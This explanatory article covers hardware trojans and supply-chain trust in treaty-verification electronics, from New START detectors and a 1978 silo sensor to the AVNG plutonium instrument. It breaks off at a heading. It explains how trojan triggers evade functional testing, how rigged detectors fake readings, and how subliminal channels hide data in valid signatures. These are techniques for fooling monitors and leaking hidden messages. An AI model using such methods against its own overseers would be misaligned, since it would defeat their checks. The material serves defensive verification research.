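# Hardware trojans and supply-chain assurance in treaty monitoring electronics

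## Why two distrustful parties must trust one device

Treaty monitoring electronics are the circuits and software inside the instruments, such as radiation detectors, cameras, electronic seals and satellite receivers, that states use to check whether another state is keeping an arms control agreement. Two governments that suspect each other of cheating have to accept readings from the same device, even though each of them, or a company within its reach, may have had a chance to alter it. A hardware trojan is a deliberate, concealed change to a chip or circuit that adds or alters a function. Supply-chain assurance means showing that nobody made such a change between the first design and use. This problem of trust dates back at least to a 1978 missile-silo sensor, and it has returned in proposals to monitor the chips that train and run large AI models.

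### A container, a detector and a green light

Suppose a treaty obliges a state to dismantle warheads and store the plutonium. An inspector from the other side is shown a sealed container that the owner says holds plutonium from a warhead. The owner won't let the inspector look inside, because the mass, shape and isotopic make-up of the metal could reveal how the weapon works. So the two sides agree on a detector that measures the radiation coming through the container wall. Its electronics compare the measurement with agreed limits and turn on a green light if the contents fit the declaration, or a red light if they do not.

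The state that owns the container is the host, and the state that sent the inspector is the monitor. Where a treaty limits both sides, each state is the host at its own sites and the monitor at the other's. An information barrier is the hardware, software and procedures that reduce the secret measurement to a red or green light. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) describes equipment of this kind for a Russian plutonium store, with "pass" and "fail" lights as an example of its limited output. A single two-colour light carries one bit. Information barriers typically let through between one and six bits, according to Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*.

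The barrier protects the host's secrets but makes it harder for the monitor to check the measurement. A physicist who could see the full radiation spectrum might notice something wrong with it, but one who sees only a green light has to trust the electronics. Geelhood and colleagues argue that if the monitor cannot establish that the detector is credible, it would be cheaper to believe what the host says about the container than what the host says about the detector.

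Each side therefore examines the device for its own reasons. In certification, the host satisfies itself that the device is safe to use near its weapons and reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. In authentication, the monitor satisfies itself that the device reports the truth. Jay Brotz of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reduces both to one test in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (2019), which is that the equipment must have the agreed functions and no additional ones. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that it has no additional functions.

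### Two harms and two suspects

The host fears that the monitor might have hidden something in the detector that carries secrets past the information barrier. It could do this without a radio transmitter, for example through the timing of the green light. If the light can come on after any of eight slightly different delays, the choice of delay carries three bits, and an inspector with a good stopwatch who measures a hundred containers collects 300 bits about the host's plutonium. The detector could also store the spectrum in its memory for the monitor to read out later in its own laboratory.

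The monitor fears that the host may have rigged the device to show a green light for a container that holds lead, or less plutonium than the host declared. The monitor could also rig the device to show red and so invent a violation, though the host would at least know that its container held what it had declared.

Both fears concern whoever was last alone with the device. Brotz classifies equipment as "host-provided" or "monitor-provided" according to which party last had sole control of it. This applies to commercial equipment too. If the host buys an ordinary detector from a catalogue and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, the monitor must treat it as host-provided. The maker's name is evidence about the device as it left the factory, but the host has since had ample opportunity to alter it.

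Under this rule, the two examinations conflict. The host wants to open the device in private to certify it properly, but Vavrek and colleagues call that access "a prime opportunity for tampering". If the monitor then takes the device home to authenticate it, the monitor becomes the last party with sole control, and the host can no longer place much trust in its own certification. Joint procedures help, as does providing identical copies and letting the monitor randomly choose some for use and some to take away.

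The rule establishes which of the two parties to suspect first, but it does not exclude tampering by anyone who handled the device earlier. A host can be the last to hold a detector and still worry about a chip inside it, if the chip came from a company that the monitor's government could pressure.

### What a hardware trojan consists of

Most hardware trojans have a trigger, which is the condition that activates the trojan, and a payload, which is what the trojan then does. In the plutonium detector, the trigger might be a particular radio pulse, and the payload a gate that forces the green light on. A trojan built for the monitor might have no external trigger and vary the delay of the light on every measurement. Some trojans add no components and instead thin a wire or weaken a transistor, which changes how the chip behaves but not its circuit diagram.

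A trojan's trigger can be very small. To recognise one specific 64-bit number, a circuit must check that 64 wires carry the right pattern of ones and zeros. Sixty-three two-input logic gates and some inverters can do this, and the chip may hold millions of gates. The trojan's designer can scatter the trigger's gates wherever there is room.

### Where a trojan can enter

Many people work on a chip before it is installed in a detector, and the first of them may never have heard of the treaty. Few companies design a whole chip from scratch. Most buy finished blocks, such as a processor core or a communications port, from other firms, often in a form that is hard for a human to read. A trojan in a purchased block enters every chip that contains the block. An employee of the design company could also add a trojan.

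Design software then turns the engineers' description of what the circuit should do into a netlist, which lists the components and their connections, and then into a layout, which fixes where everything goes on the silicon. Tampered software could add gates that appear nowhere in the description, so reviewing the description would not reveal them.

A mask maker turns the layout into plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and a factory called a foundry prints those layers onto silicon. Someone at either place could add components in unused space or alter the properties of existing ones. Another plant cuts the finished silicon into separate chips and encloses each in a package with metal contacts. At this stage an attacker could substitute a different chip under the same markings or put a second one in the package.

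Once the chips are made, an attacker no longer needs a chip factory to tamper with the instrument. Whoever assembles the circuit board can add a part or swap one for a lookalike, and whoever ships the finished instrument can open the crate and alter it. Maintenance creates new opportunities for as long as the instrument is in service, because every repair, spare part and software update puts something new inside a device that both parties had already accepted.

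An attacker has to weigh tampering early in the supply chain against tampering late. A change at the foundry is extremely hard to see, but the attacker may not know which of a million identical chips will go into a treaty instrument, or what circuit will surround it. A change during shipping can target the right device, but is more likely to leave marks that a careful inspector could find.

Brotz proposes following the device along the same path and checking each product against the one before it. The parties first agree on a list of permitted functions. They then compare the circuit diagram with that list, the netlist with the diagram, the board layout with the netlist, and the finished board with the layout. Each product that passes becomes the trusted reference for the next comparison. The logic is sound, but the chain is only as reliable as its weakest comparison. Brotz concedes that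 comparing functions leaves room for doubt and that in many cases the tools for it are still being researched or do not exist. The method also suits equipment that the parties design for the purpose, because they are not given the same view of a commercial chip.

### Why functional testing cannot exclude a trojan

Testing the finished device, which engineers call functional testing, would be much easier. The monitor could hold a known radioactive source in front of the detector and see whether the light turns green, then take the source away and see whether it turns red. This is good evidence for the first half of Brotz's test, that the device does what the parties agreed, but it is nearly useless for the second half, because a device containing a trojan with a well-chosen trigger works correctly until the trigger occurs.

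The arithmetic for the 64-bit trigger shows how lopsided the contest is. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A tester who tried a billion different values every second would need about 585 years to run through them all:

2^64 ÷ 10^9 per second ≈ 1.84 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years

After one year the tester would have covered about 0.17 percent of the possible values. Picking values at random is slower because some come up more than once. After the same 585 years, the chance of having hit the right one would be about 63 percent. The builder of the trojan needed a few dozen gates to make the search this long, and could double the length of the trigger with a few dozen more.

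A radiation detector would also run far fewer than a billion tests a second, because it has to wait for particles to arrive. Vavrek and colleagues used 30-second measurements in their laboratory demonstration. At that pace, eight hours of uninterrupted testing yields 960 measurements.

The trigger can also be a radio signal, a temperature, the number of times the device has been switched on, or a particular sequence of events, rather than a number that the tester could enter. Geelhood and colleagues conclude that functional testing alone would miss a hidden feature of this kind "unless the host is compelled to supply the trigger signal". A host that controls the signal can withhold it during the tests.

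Vavrek and colleagues worked through some examples in software, using logic that would also fit in a circuit. In one, the host knows that the inspection will take place on a Friday between two and three in the afternoon. It alters the detector to duplicate a random 10 percent of the gamma rays it records, only during that hour. The host then presents a weapon from which it has removed 10 percent of the gamma-emitting material. The readings look right to the inspectors, and over many weapons the host builds up a secret stock of the material. A second version, which needs no clock, compares the total count with the expected one and adds or drops counts to make up the difference.

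A good tester can catch both of these by setting the device's clock to different hours or changing the detector settings so that the totals come out wrong. The third example is harder to catch because the altered device analyses the radiation and acts only when it detects weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Inspectors usually prefer to test with something more convenient, such as the small caesium-137 source in the demonstration, which would never set off that trigger. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors may need to test with standard uranium and plutonium sources, which are more difficult to work with in the field.

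A test can catch a trojan only if the trojan cannot distinguish the test from a real inspection. The monitor can make its tests more realistic, but they cannot fully match the inspection as long as the host is free to add a private signal on the day. The host, which worries about leaks, is worse off in one respect, because a detector can leak information while showing the correct light every time. Since watching the light cannot reveal a leak, the host has to monitor everything else, including radio emissions, power use, timing and memory.

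### How New START dealt with inspection equipment

New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, contained detailed rules on this problem in its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*. The rules covered a neutron detector used only to confirm that an object on a missile or bomber was non-nuclear, as the host had declared.

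The calculation was simple enough to do by hand, and the host could insist that it be done that way. The escorts first took two readings of the natural background, at least 50 metres from the missile or bomber. The object passed as non-nuclear if its average reading was no higher than *B* + 4√*B*, rounded up, where *B* was the average of the two background readings. With a background of 400 counts, the limit was 480. To pass off a warhead that gave 900 counts, a host would have needed a trojan payload that discarded about 47 percent of them.

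By default, the monitor supplied the detector. Before the first inspection with such equipment, it had to give the host one sample of each model to buy or examine, and the host had 30 days from receipt to say whether it would allow that model. (Vavrek and colleagues describe this as delivery 30 days before an inspection, but the annex gives the host 30 days to reply.) If the host agreed, the monitor could bring one to three sets to each airport where its inspectors entered the country. The host then had eight hours to examine them. It could take the equipment partly apart while the monitor's representatives watched, as long as its methods did not damage the detector or stop it from doing its job.

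The sets then stayed in a secure room in the host's country, inside tamper-proof containers that the monitor had supplied. At the start of an inspection, the inspectors checked the containers for tampering, picked one set and had up to four hours to confirm that it worked. They took background readings, then held a small calibration source against the detector. Two readings of the source could differ by up to 30 percent of their average, and the detector's sensitivity had to be within 15 percent of its laboratory value. If the two governments agreed to use the host's detectors instead, similar rules applied in reverse. The monitor received the sample and documents on how the equipment worked, and the monitor's people took it partly apart, put their own seals on the cases and could look at every spare battery.

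These rules gave little protection against a hardware trojan. Eight hours of non-damaging inspection might well reveal an extra circuit board or an antenna, but not a few dozen extra gates inside a chip. The functional test had such wide tolerances that the detector could have passed even if its sensitivity had permanently changed by a tenth. Vavrek and colleagues make much the same assessment, and note that there was little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering. The rules were tolerable because little depended on the detector. It counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that something was absent, and such a count reveals almost nothing about how a warhead is built. A treaty that required measurements of the warheads themselves would need more complex instruments, which both Brotz and Vavrek and colleagues expect to be much harder to trust.

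No such treaty is in prospect. New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, and the two governments extended it for five years in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). It expired in February 2026, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). President Trump had turned down a Russian offer to keep respecting its central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a "dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but in December there were still no negotiations on a successor.

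## The 1978 missile silo sensor that could have leaked locations

In 1978 the United States considered placing a Soviet-supplied electronic unit permanently in every silo of an American missile field to report to Moscow whether a missile was there. This was far more intrusive than inspections under New START, in which inspectors brought a neutron counter to a missile for a few hours. Each unit was supposed to send only one bit, but Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked out that it could send more without the Americans being able to detect it.

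The story comes from Simmons himself, who told it some twenty years later in *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) and elsewhere, and from writers who relied on him. These include Ross Anderson, in the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, and Klaus Schmeh, on ScienceBlogs in 2018.

### One bit from each of 1,000 silos

American planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles before anyone launched them. One plan was to use giant trucks to move about 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, without letting observers tell whether a given truck was carrying a missile. An attacker with 100 warheads, each certain to destroy one silo, would expect to hit about ten missiles, but could hit all 100 with a list of the occupied silos.

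The secrecy that protected the missiles also made it hard to prove that there were only 100 of them. Spot checks would not have helped much. If the Soviets could open 20 silos of their choice, for example, they would find an average of two missiles if the Americans were honest and four if they had secretly deployed 200. If the Soviets protested only on finding six or more, they would wrongly accuse an honest United States about 1 percent of the time, but they would detect a deployment of 200 only about one time in five. According to ScienceBlogs, random checks seemed too inaccurate, so the US military asked the defence company TRW to work with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, to find another method.

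Their solution was a sealed unit in each silo, with sensors to detect a missile and mechanisms to destroy the unit if anyone tampered with it. The United States was the host and the Soviet Union was the monitor. A cryptographic module built by the Soviets would add a digital signature to the unit's answer about whether the silo held a missile. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key, which others can check but cannot produce without the key. The signed answers would pass through an American monitoring facility on their way to Moscow, where the Soviets would count the missiles. Without signatures, the Americans could have sent Moscow "no missile" from every silo.

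Ten extra bits in an answer would have been enough to identify the silo it came from, because ten bits can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. Nine bits would have been too few, since they can distinguish only 512. Only the 100 or so units that reported a missile would have needed to send the extra bits.

The unit would also have needed some record of which silo it was in, and the published accounts are vague about this. According to Schmeh's summary on ScienceBlogs, each unit stored a serial number for its site, and only the Americans knew which number belonged to which silo. A leaked serial number would not have revealed a location by itself, but it might have been enough if the Soviets could work out once where each unit was, for example by watching the installation, because the silos did not move.

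The experts had already approved the protocol by the time the plan reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware and had no part in the cryptography. But Simmons had long experience of keeping nuclear weapons under control. Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons* credits the group he led in the 1960s with the first permissive action link, an electromechanical lock that stops unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Simmons saw that the Soviets could build a module whose valid signatures also carried extra information.

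Some of the background may be wrong. Simmons wrote that the missiles were Minutemen, but one of Schmeh's readers objected that SALT II, the 1979 arms limitation agreement, did not require a cut in Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the MX, a newer missile. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* describes the MX plan in very similar terms, with missiles shuttling between protected shelters in a "shell game". But the figure of 1,000 silos fits the Minuteman, since the United States had about that many in the 1970s. Simmons was also working from old notes, some of which he no longer understood. These doubts do not affect the mathematical flaw in the signatures, which he began publishing in the early 1980s.

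The United States never built the system. According to ScienceBlogs, Simmons attributed this to its high cost, not the leak. Critics of the MX also objected to the expense, the environmental damage, and the years of construction, during which the Soviets might have built enough missiles to target every shelter.

### Two secret keys that hide one bit

A subliminal channel hides extra information in a valid digital signature or a similar proof that a message is genuine. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) explains the idea using a channel that carries a single bit.

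The Americans, as hosts, will not let a message leave their territory unless they can read it. The two sides therefore use different keys for encryption and decryption. The Soviets keep the encryption key secret inside the sealed module and give the Americans the decryption key. The Americans can then decrypt each message, confirm that it contains only what they expect and send it on, but they cannot forge one.

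Moscow recognises a genuine message by a pattern agreed in advance. In Simmons's example, a 48-bit message is followed by 16 zeros. An encrypted message made up at random would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to a number that ends in those 16 zeros.

To cheat, the Soviets build the module with two encryption keys. Every message then has two encrypted forms, and a single decryption key turns both back into the original message. The module uses the first encryption key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The Soviets decrypt the message, encrypt it again with each key and see which result matches the one that arrived. The Americans hold only the decryption key, so they get the correct message either way and conclude that it conceals nothing. Simmons points out that this is, "technically speaking", true, because the hidden bit lies in the choice between the two encrypted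 forms.

Hiding one bit this way doubles the number of encrypted messages that count as genuine, so a random forgery succeeds 1 time in 32,768. Hiding ten bits would take 1,024 encryption keys and raise the chance of a successful forgery to 1 in 64. Simmons recalls that the earliest channels could carry only a couple of bits, so a silo unit might have needed about five answers to send ten.

### A hidden number in an ElGamal signature

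Newer signature schemes soon made room for far more hidden data. In the 1985 paper, Simmons hides messages in two of them. John Pollard broke the first scheme within a week of the conference where Simmons presented the work. The second, Taher ElGamal's, requires a new random number for every signature, and a dishonest module uses its hidden message in place of that number.

A real system would use a prime number hundreds of digits long, but the steps are the same with a prime of 23 and a base of 5. If the module's secret key is 6, its public key is 5^6 mod 23 = 8, where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. The Americans know the prime, the base and the public key, but not the secret key.

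Suppose that the number 7 stands for "missile" and that the module is to hide the value 3. It first computes

x = 5^3 mod 23 = 10

and then finds the number y that satisfies

7 = (6 × 10) + (3 × y) mod 22

The second line uses 22, one less than the prime. It gives y = 19, because 60 + 57 = 117, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 22. The module sends the message 7 with the signature (10, 19).

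To check the signature, the Americans raise the public key to the power x, raise x to the power y and multiply the results. The product should equal the base raised to the power of the message:

8^10 × 10^19 mod 23 = 3 × 21 mod 23 = 17

5^7 mod 23 = 17

The two sides match, so the signature is valid. Moscow makes the same check, but it also knows the secret key. It can therefore subtract 6 × 10 from the message, which gives −53, or 13 mod 22. Moscow then looks for the number that gives 13 mod 22 when multiplied by 19. The only one is 3, since 3 × 19 = 57 = 44 + 13.

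The signature is valid, so the Americans see nothing wrong. An honest module that drew 3 as its random number would have sent the same message. To recover the 3, the Americans would have to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. That is easy with such a small prime, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer with a well-chosen prime hundreds of digits long.

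The Americans could still catch a careless cheat. If the module used the plain silo number as its hidden value, they could compute the first 1,000 powers of the base and look for a match with x. If it used the same value twice, x would repeat. The Soviets would avoid both mistakes by encrypting the silo number together with some random digits, so that the hidden value looked random and changed every time.

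A signed message in this scheme is three times as long as the message alone. Simmons reckons that one third carries the message and another third protects it against forgery, which leaves a third free for hidden information. He acknowledged in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994) that whoever reads the hidden message has to know the signer's secret key, and could therefore forge the signer's signatures. This would not have troubled the Soviets, because they would have both made the module and received its messages.

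A cruder method works even if the recipient does not know the key. The module tries random numbers until x contains the ten bits it needs to send, in a position agreed beforehand. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues estimate in *The Newton Channel* that this takes about a thousand tries for ten bits. Each further bit doubles the expected number of tries, so the method is impractical for long messages but good enough for a silo number.

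The ElGamal example shows how such a leak works, but the 1978 module could not have used ElGamal's scheme. Anderson and colleagues write that an early design for the treaty equipment relied on discrete logarithms, the mathematics behind that scheme. This is hard to reconcile with the 1985 paper, in which Simmons says that ElGamal's scheme appeared only after 1983 and that an earlier channel of his depended on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

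### Was the leak easy to prevent?

The NSA reportedly replied that Simmons's method worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent in practice. This account comes from ScienceBlogs, which got it from Simmons, the other party to the argument. The NSA's claim can still be tested by trying the remedies.

If the Americans dictated the random number, which is the simplest idea, they could work out the secret key. Knowing that the number in the example was 3, they could rearrange the signing equation to find that the key is either 6 or 17, then use the public key to rule out 17. They could then remove the unit's messages and sign "no missile" for a silo that had one. The host therefore must not know the random number, and the monitor must not be free to choose it.

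Another remedy is to use a signature scheme that needs no random number. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends RSA, which already existed in 1978. With an honest RSA key, each message has exactly one valid signature, so the module cannot choose among several.

The Soviets would supply the key, so the Americans could not assume it was honest. An RSA public key consists of a modulus and an exponent. A signature is valid if raising it to the power of the exponent, then taking the remainder after dividing by the modulus, gives the message. With a modulus of 77 and an exponent of 3, the message 8 has three valid signatures, 2, 46 and 57, and the choice among them can carry about 1.6 hidden bits. With an exponent of 7, each message would have only one. Factoring 77 into 7 × 11 shows which exponents allow several signatures, but the Americans could not factor a modulus of realistic size. They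 could instead insist on a prime exponent larger than the modulus, which rules out multiple signatures, or demand a proof that the modulus has the right form without disclosing its factors. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) includes a proof of this kind in a related scheme, and the host needs to see it only once.

The third option is for both sides to contribute to the random number, using a procedure that Bruce Schneier sets out in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. With the small numbers used earlier, the module picks 3 and sends the Americans 5^3 mod 23 = 10. The Americans pick 13 and send it to the module. The module must now sign with 3 × 13 = 39, or 17 mod 22, which makes x = 5^17 mod 23 = 15. The Americans can calculate that 10^13 mod 23 is also 15, which confirms that the module followed the rule without revealing the 3 or the 17.

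This works, but it gives the Americans a hidden channel of their own. They can compute x before they reply, so they can try different numbers until x contains the bits they want. Simmons named this the "Cuckoo's Channel". It would probably not have mattered much for a signature that went straight to Moscow, but it could matter in a treaty where many countries receive the data. Desmedt deals with the problem in another signature scheme by having the signer first send its number encrypted, so that the host replies without seeing it. The signer reveals the number only after that reply.

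Desmedt also describes a protocol for authenticating messages in which the host multiplies the numbers it receives by random numbers of its own before passing them on. This removes anything hidden in the original numbers, but the recipient can still confirm who sent the message. The sender can still leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which forces the host to stop the exchange, but the host would notice and could take action. Desmedt warns that a sender could also leak information by slightly varying the timing or shape of the radio signal, which requires a separate remedy. In the silo case, the American monitoring facility could have stored each answer and sent it out as a new signal at a fixed time.

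So the NSA had a point, since at least the RSA remedy was feasible in 1978. It is less clear that the remedy was "easy", because the experts had approved the protocol without knowing that it had a flaw to fix. Ten years later, Desmedt still described the general problem as open since Simmons first published on it.

The remedies also differ in what the host has to take on trust. If the two sides generate the random number jointly, the Americans can check every signature as it comes out. If they instead agree on a fixed rule, the module calculates the number from the message and a secret seed. The rule determines the number, but the Americans cannot tell from a signature whether the module followed it, because they cannot know the seed, which would lead them to the secret key. They would have to inspect the circuit that does the calculation and then make sure that the same circuit went into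 the silo. A hardware trojan could follow the rule during the inspection and break it afterwards. Once the module was in place, the seals and self-destruct mechanisms that kept the Americans from forging answers would also keep them from looking inside.

### Seismic stations with keys that nobody held

Sandia faced much the same problem with instruments for detecting underground nuclear tests. Shock waves from a small explosion fade with distance, so each country would need to place seismometers on the other's territory and leave them unattended.

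*Nuclear Command and Control* describes a design in which the seismometers sit in a steel tube inside a drill hole filled with concrete. Digging them out would shake them, so they would probably record the tampering. The station would produce about 100 million bits of data a day and sign them with RSA.

The designers also had to decide who should hold the signing key. If an official of one country had created it, that country could disown an embarrassing record by claiming that the official had defected and forged the signature. The station was therefore to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed the package, so that no one would ever hold the secret key.

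Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) gives a rather different account of the National Seismic Station, an unattended station that the laboratory had developed in less than 18 months. The station stored several years' worth of keys in advance and switched to a new one at regular intervals. For each second of data, it computed an authentication word from the data and the current key. The keys were kept down the hole next to the seismometers, shielded against probing with radiation, and the station would destroy them if anyone tried to raise the package. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work, or one may describe a proposal and the other what Sandia built.

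The National Seismic Station did not encrypt its data, so the host could read the measurements immediately. But a host without the key could not check the authentication word, and some of the word's bits could have carried another message. Simmons describes a partial solution for systems with a single shared key, in which the monitor hands over each key once it is no longer in use and the host then checks the old messages. The host has to trust the monitor until then, and any secret has already left the country by the time the host can check. With a two-key system such as RSA, the host can check each message before sending it on. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 Sandia paper, recommended public-key authentication for the worldwide network of stations that would monitor a complete test ban.

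Simmons eventually proposed linking two or more authentication systems, each supplied by a different party, so that each party had to trust only the system it supplied. No party could forge a record without the help of all the others. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he wrote that after nearly two decades "a complete technical solution is in hand". This was true only in a narrow sense, because the paper assumes that a suitable data collection system exists and that manipulating the data is the only way to cheat.

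A hardware trojan breaks that assumption. Whoever built the part of the seismic station that generated the keys could have limited it to a trillion possible keys, few enough to search by computer, and then worked out which one the station was using. Anderson and colleagues mention that a station that signed with random numbers could also have leaked its key through a subliminal channel. At ten bits per signature, a 160-bit key would be fully leaked after 16 signatures. The designers knew that each side would suspect the other's equipment of having hidden functions, and *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that they proposed making several copies of each device and letting the other side take some apart.

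## A plutonium detector built by the country being inspected

At Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals, Russia was to build the instruments that would assure the United States about plutonium from Russian warheads. The danger was that Russia could build an instrument that showed a green light whenever Russia wanted it to. With the 1978 silo unit, the monitor had built one of the modules, and the danger was that the module would reveal too much.

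### Russian instruments for a Russian store

The United States was paying for much of the Mayak store. GAO (1999), the US Congress's auditor, put the estimated American cost at $413 million, up from $275 million. Negotiators had drafted a transparency agreement but had not concluded it.

Bukharin notes in *Russian and US technology development in support of nuclear warhead and material* that Russian law classified the isotopic make-up of plutonium, so American inspectors could not simply read a spectrum. An earlier plan for mutual inspections had also collapsed over classification, even though experts from both countries had agreed on what to measure, including the shape of the object in the container, according to the Office of Nonproliferation Research and Engineering's *Technology R&D for Arms Control* (2001).

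Geelhood and colleagues wrote their guidelines at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, before Russia had built the Mayak instruments. In their plan, one instrument would check every arriving canister for plutonium with a weapons-grade mix of isotopes. Another would measure a random sample of the stored canisters during inspections and also check the mass of the plutonium and whether it was metal. Seals, cameras and simple radiation sensors would guard the canisters between visits.

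Russia was to supply the equipment so that no secrets would reach the Americans. According to Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, hosts also end up supplying such equipment, even when both sides design it, because anything used in a nuclear facility has to meet the host's own safety and security rules.

A rigged detector would have ruined the sampling plan as well as the individual readings. If one canister in ten were a fake, a random sample of 30 would include at least one fake about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). But including a fake in the sample helps only if it fails the inspectors' measurement. If the detector passed fakes on command, measuring 300 canisters would reveal no more than measuring 30.

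The store began accepting weapons-grade material in July 2006, when outsiders still did not know whether the two governments had agreed on transparency. *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (Kovchegin, 2020) puts the amount stored there at 25 tons.

### What counts as a hidden switch

Geelhood and colleagues define a hidden switch as a concealed feature that makes the instrument give a wrong result in response to a transmitted signal or some set of circumstances. The switch can be in the software or in a circuit, and a switch in a circuit is a hardware trojan that benefits the host.

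An operator could trigger it by holding a button down slightly longer than usual, or by waiting an agreed number of seconds between two presses. The host also chooses the bar code on each canister and can adjust the canister's weight, so an instrument that records either one gives the host another way to send a signal. Unused sockets on a circuit board are another risk.

A trojan's payload could tamper with the multichannel analyser, which sorts gamma rays by energy and counts them. Some analysers have several memory buffers. A rigged one could keep an old spectrum from genuine plutonium in a spare buffer and substitute it for the spectrum of whatever is in the canister.

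The guidelines give a remedy for each of these. A simple latch behind the button can signal that someone pressed it without revealing how long they held it. The designers can connect unused input lines to ground, and the analyser can clear all its buffers before every measurement. The monitor should also have the complete source code and circuit diagrams, and should examine a duplicate of the system in private.

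But one input has to stay open, because the detector must receive radiation from the canister. A host could add a trace of a radioactive isotope whose gamma rays trigger a hidden switch. Geelhood and colleagues plan to feed the analysis software spectra with unexpected peaks, mainly to find out when it makes mistakes. Such a test might set off the switch by chance, but the tester would have to try the right peak, perhaps at the right strength.

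All this work is expensive, but the guidelines' argument about cost implies that without it, a green light is no better evidence than the host's word. That argument is convincing when the suspect is the Russian government, but weaker when the suspects are a few employees stealing plutonium without the government's knowledge. Geelhood and colleagues similarly argue that host-supplied seals are of little use against a state that can replace them, but may have some value against insiders who take one to ten canisters. The same should be true of a host-supplied detector, provided that the thieves do not control it.

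### The Los Alamos demonstration and the green light

The Americans had already tried to show that a host-built detector could be trusted. In August 2000, acting as the host, they invited a Russian delegation to Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, to see an instrument measure a real plutonium pit, the core of a nuclear weapon. One stated aim, according to White's *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (2012), was to convince the Russians that an inspecting party could fully authenticate the system.

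The instrument checked six attributes and reported each only as yes or no. It tested whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 500 grams of it, whether its isotopic mix was weapons-grade, whether it had been separated before 1997, whether it was free of oxide and whether it was roughly symmetrical. The whole measurement took about an hour.

The Americans first measured two unclassified samples, an asymmetric array of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide, and let the Russians see the detailed results. They then switched to secure mode, in which only the lights were visible, and measured the pit. Next, the Russians chose one of the unclassified samples, the oxide, to be measured again in secure mode. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes the event as successful and reports that the pit was shown to have its declared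 characteristics and that no secrets were released.

In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, Princeton disarmament researcher Alex Glaser recounts that a Russian inspector said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery. Glaser places this in the "early 2000s" and does not name the event, but it was probably the Los Alamos demonstration.

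Taken literally, the joke was unfair, because the oxide sample should have failed the oxide test and an LED on a battery cannot indicate a failure. Measuring the oxide again in secure mode would also have exposed a switch that turned every light green in that mode. But the Americans had built the instrument and were operating it, so they could have sent it a secret signal just before measuring the pit.

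American experts also had doubts. Geelhood and colleagues found that a card in the computer that produced the final results contained a programmable chip, which loaded its configuration each time it powered up. The designers provided no way to check the intended configuration or to confirm that the chip had loaded the right one. The card, or the software on that computer, could easily have defeated the simple circuit meant to protect the results from tampering. The computers also ran MS-DOS, whose source code was not generally available at the time. White writes that the team documented the system "as if" Russia were going to authenticate it, which suggests that Russia never did.

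### How the AVNG measured plutonium

Russia's counterpart was the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays). It did much the same job as the instruments planned for Mayak and took the same type of canister, but it was not one of them. It grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency studied how the agency could inspect plutonium from weapons without learning secrets. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, 2010) dates the contract to 30 November 2001. A nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, Russia, built the instrument with American money and demonstrated it in June 2009.

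The AVNG had three pairs of red and green lights. They showed whether the canister contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. A low ratio is typical of weapons-grade plutonium.

A germanium detector measured gamma rays to answer the first and last of these questions. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so peaks at those energies show that plutonium is present. The AVNG calculated the isotope ratio from the relative strength of peaks in a narrow band near 640 kiloelectronvolts (keV).

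Measuring the plutonium's mass required detecting both gamma rays and neutrons. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons almost at once. A ring of helium-filled tubes around the canister counted neutrons that arrived close together, which gave the rate of splitting and hence the mass of plutonium-240. Dividing that mass by plutonium-240's share of the plutonium, determined from the gamma rays, gave the total plutonium mass.

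The neutron count alone was not enough to determine the plutonium mass, as two of the test sources show. One held 1,000 grams of plutonium, of which 17.2 percent, or 172 grams, was plutonium-240. The other held 2,000 grams, of which 8.65 percent, or 173 grams, was plutonium-240. Ignoring smaller contributions from other isotopes, the two would have produced almost the same neutron signal, although one held twice as much plutonium. Because the mass depended on both the neutron count and the plutonium-240 share, a cheating host could use a switch to inflate it either by adding neutron counts or by making the share look smaller. The second method would also help a canister pass the ratio test.

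### A computer that should not know the mode

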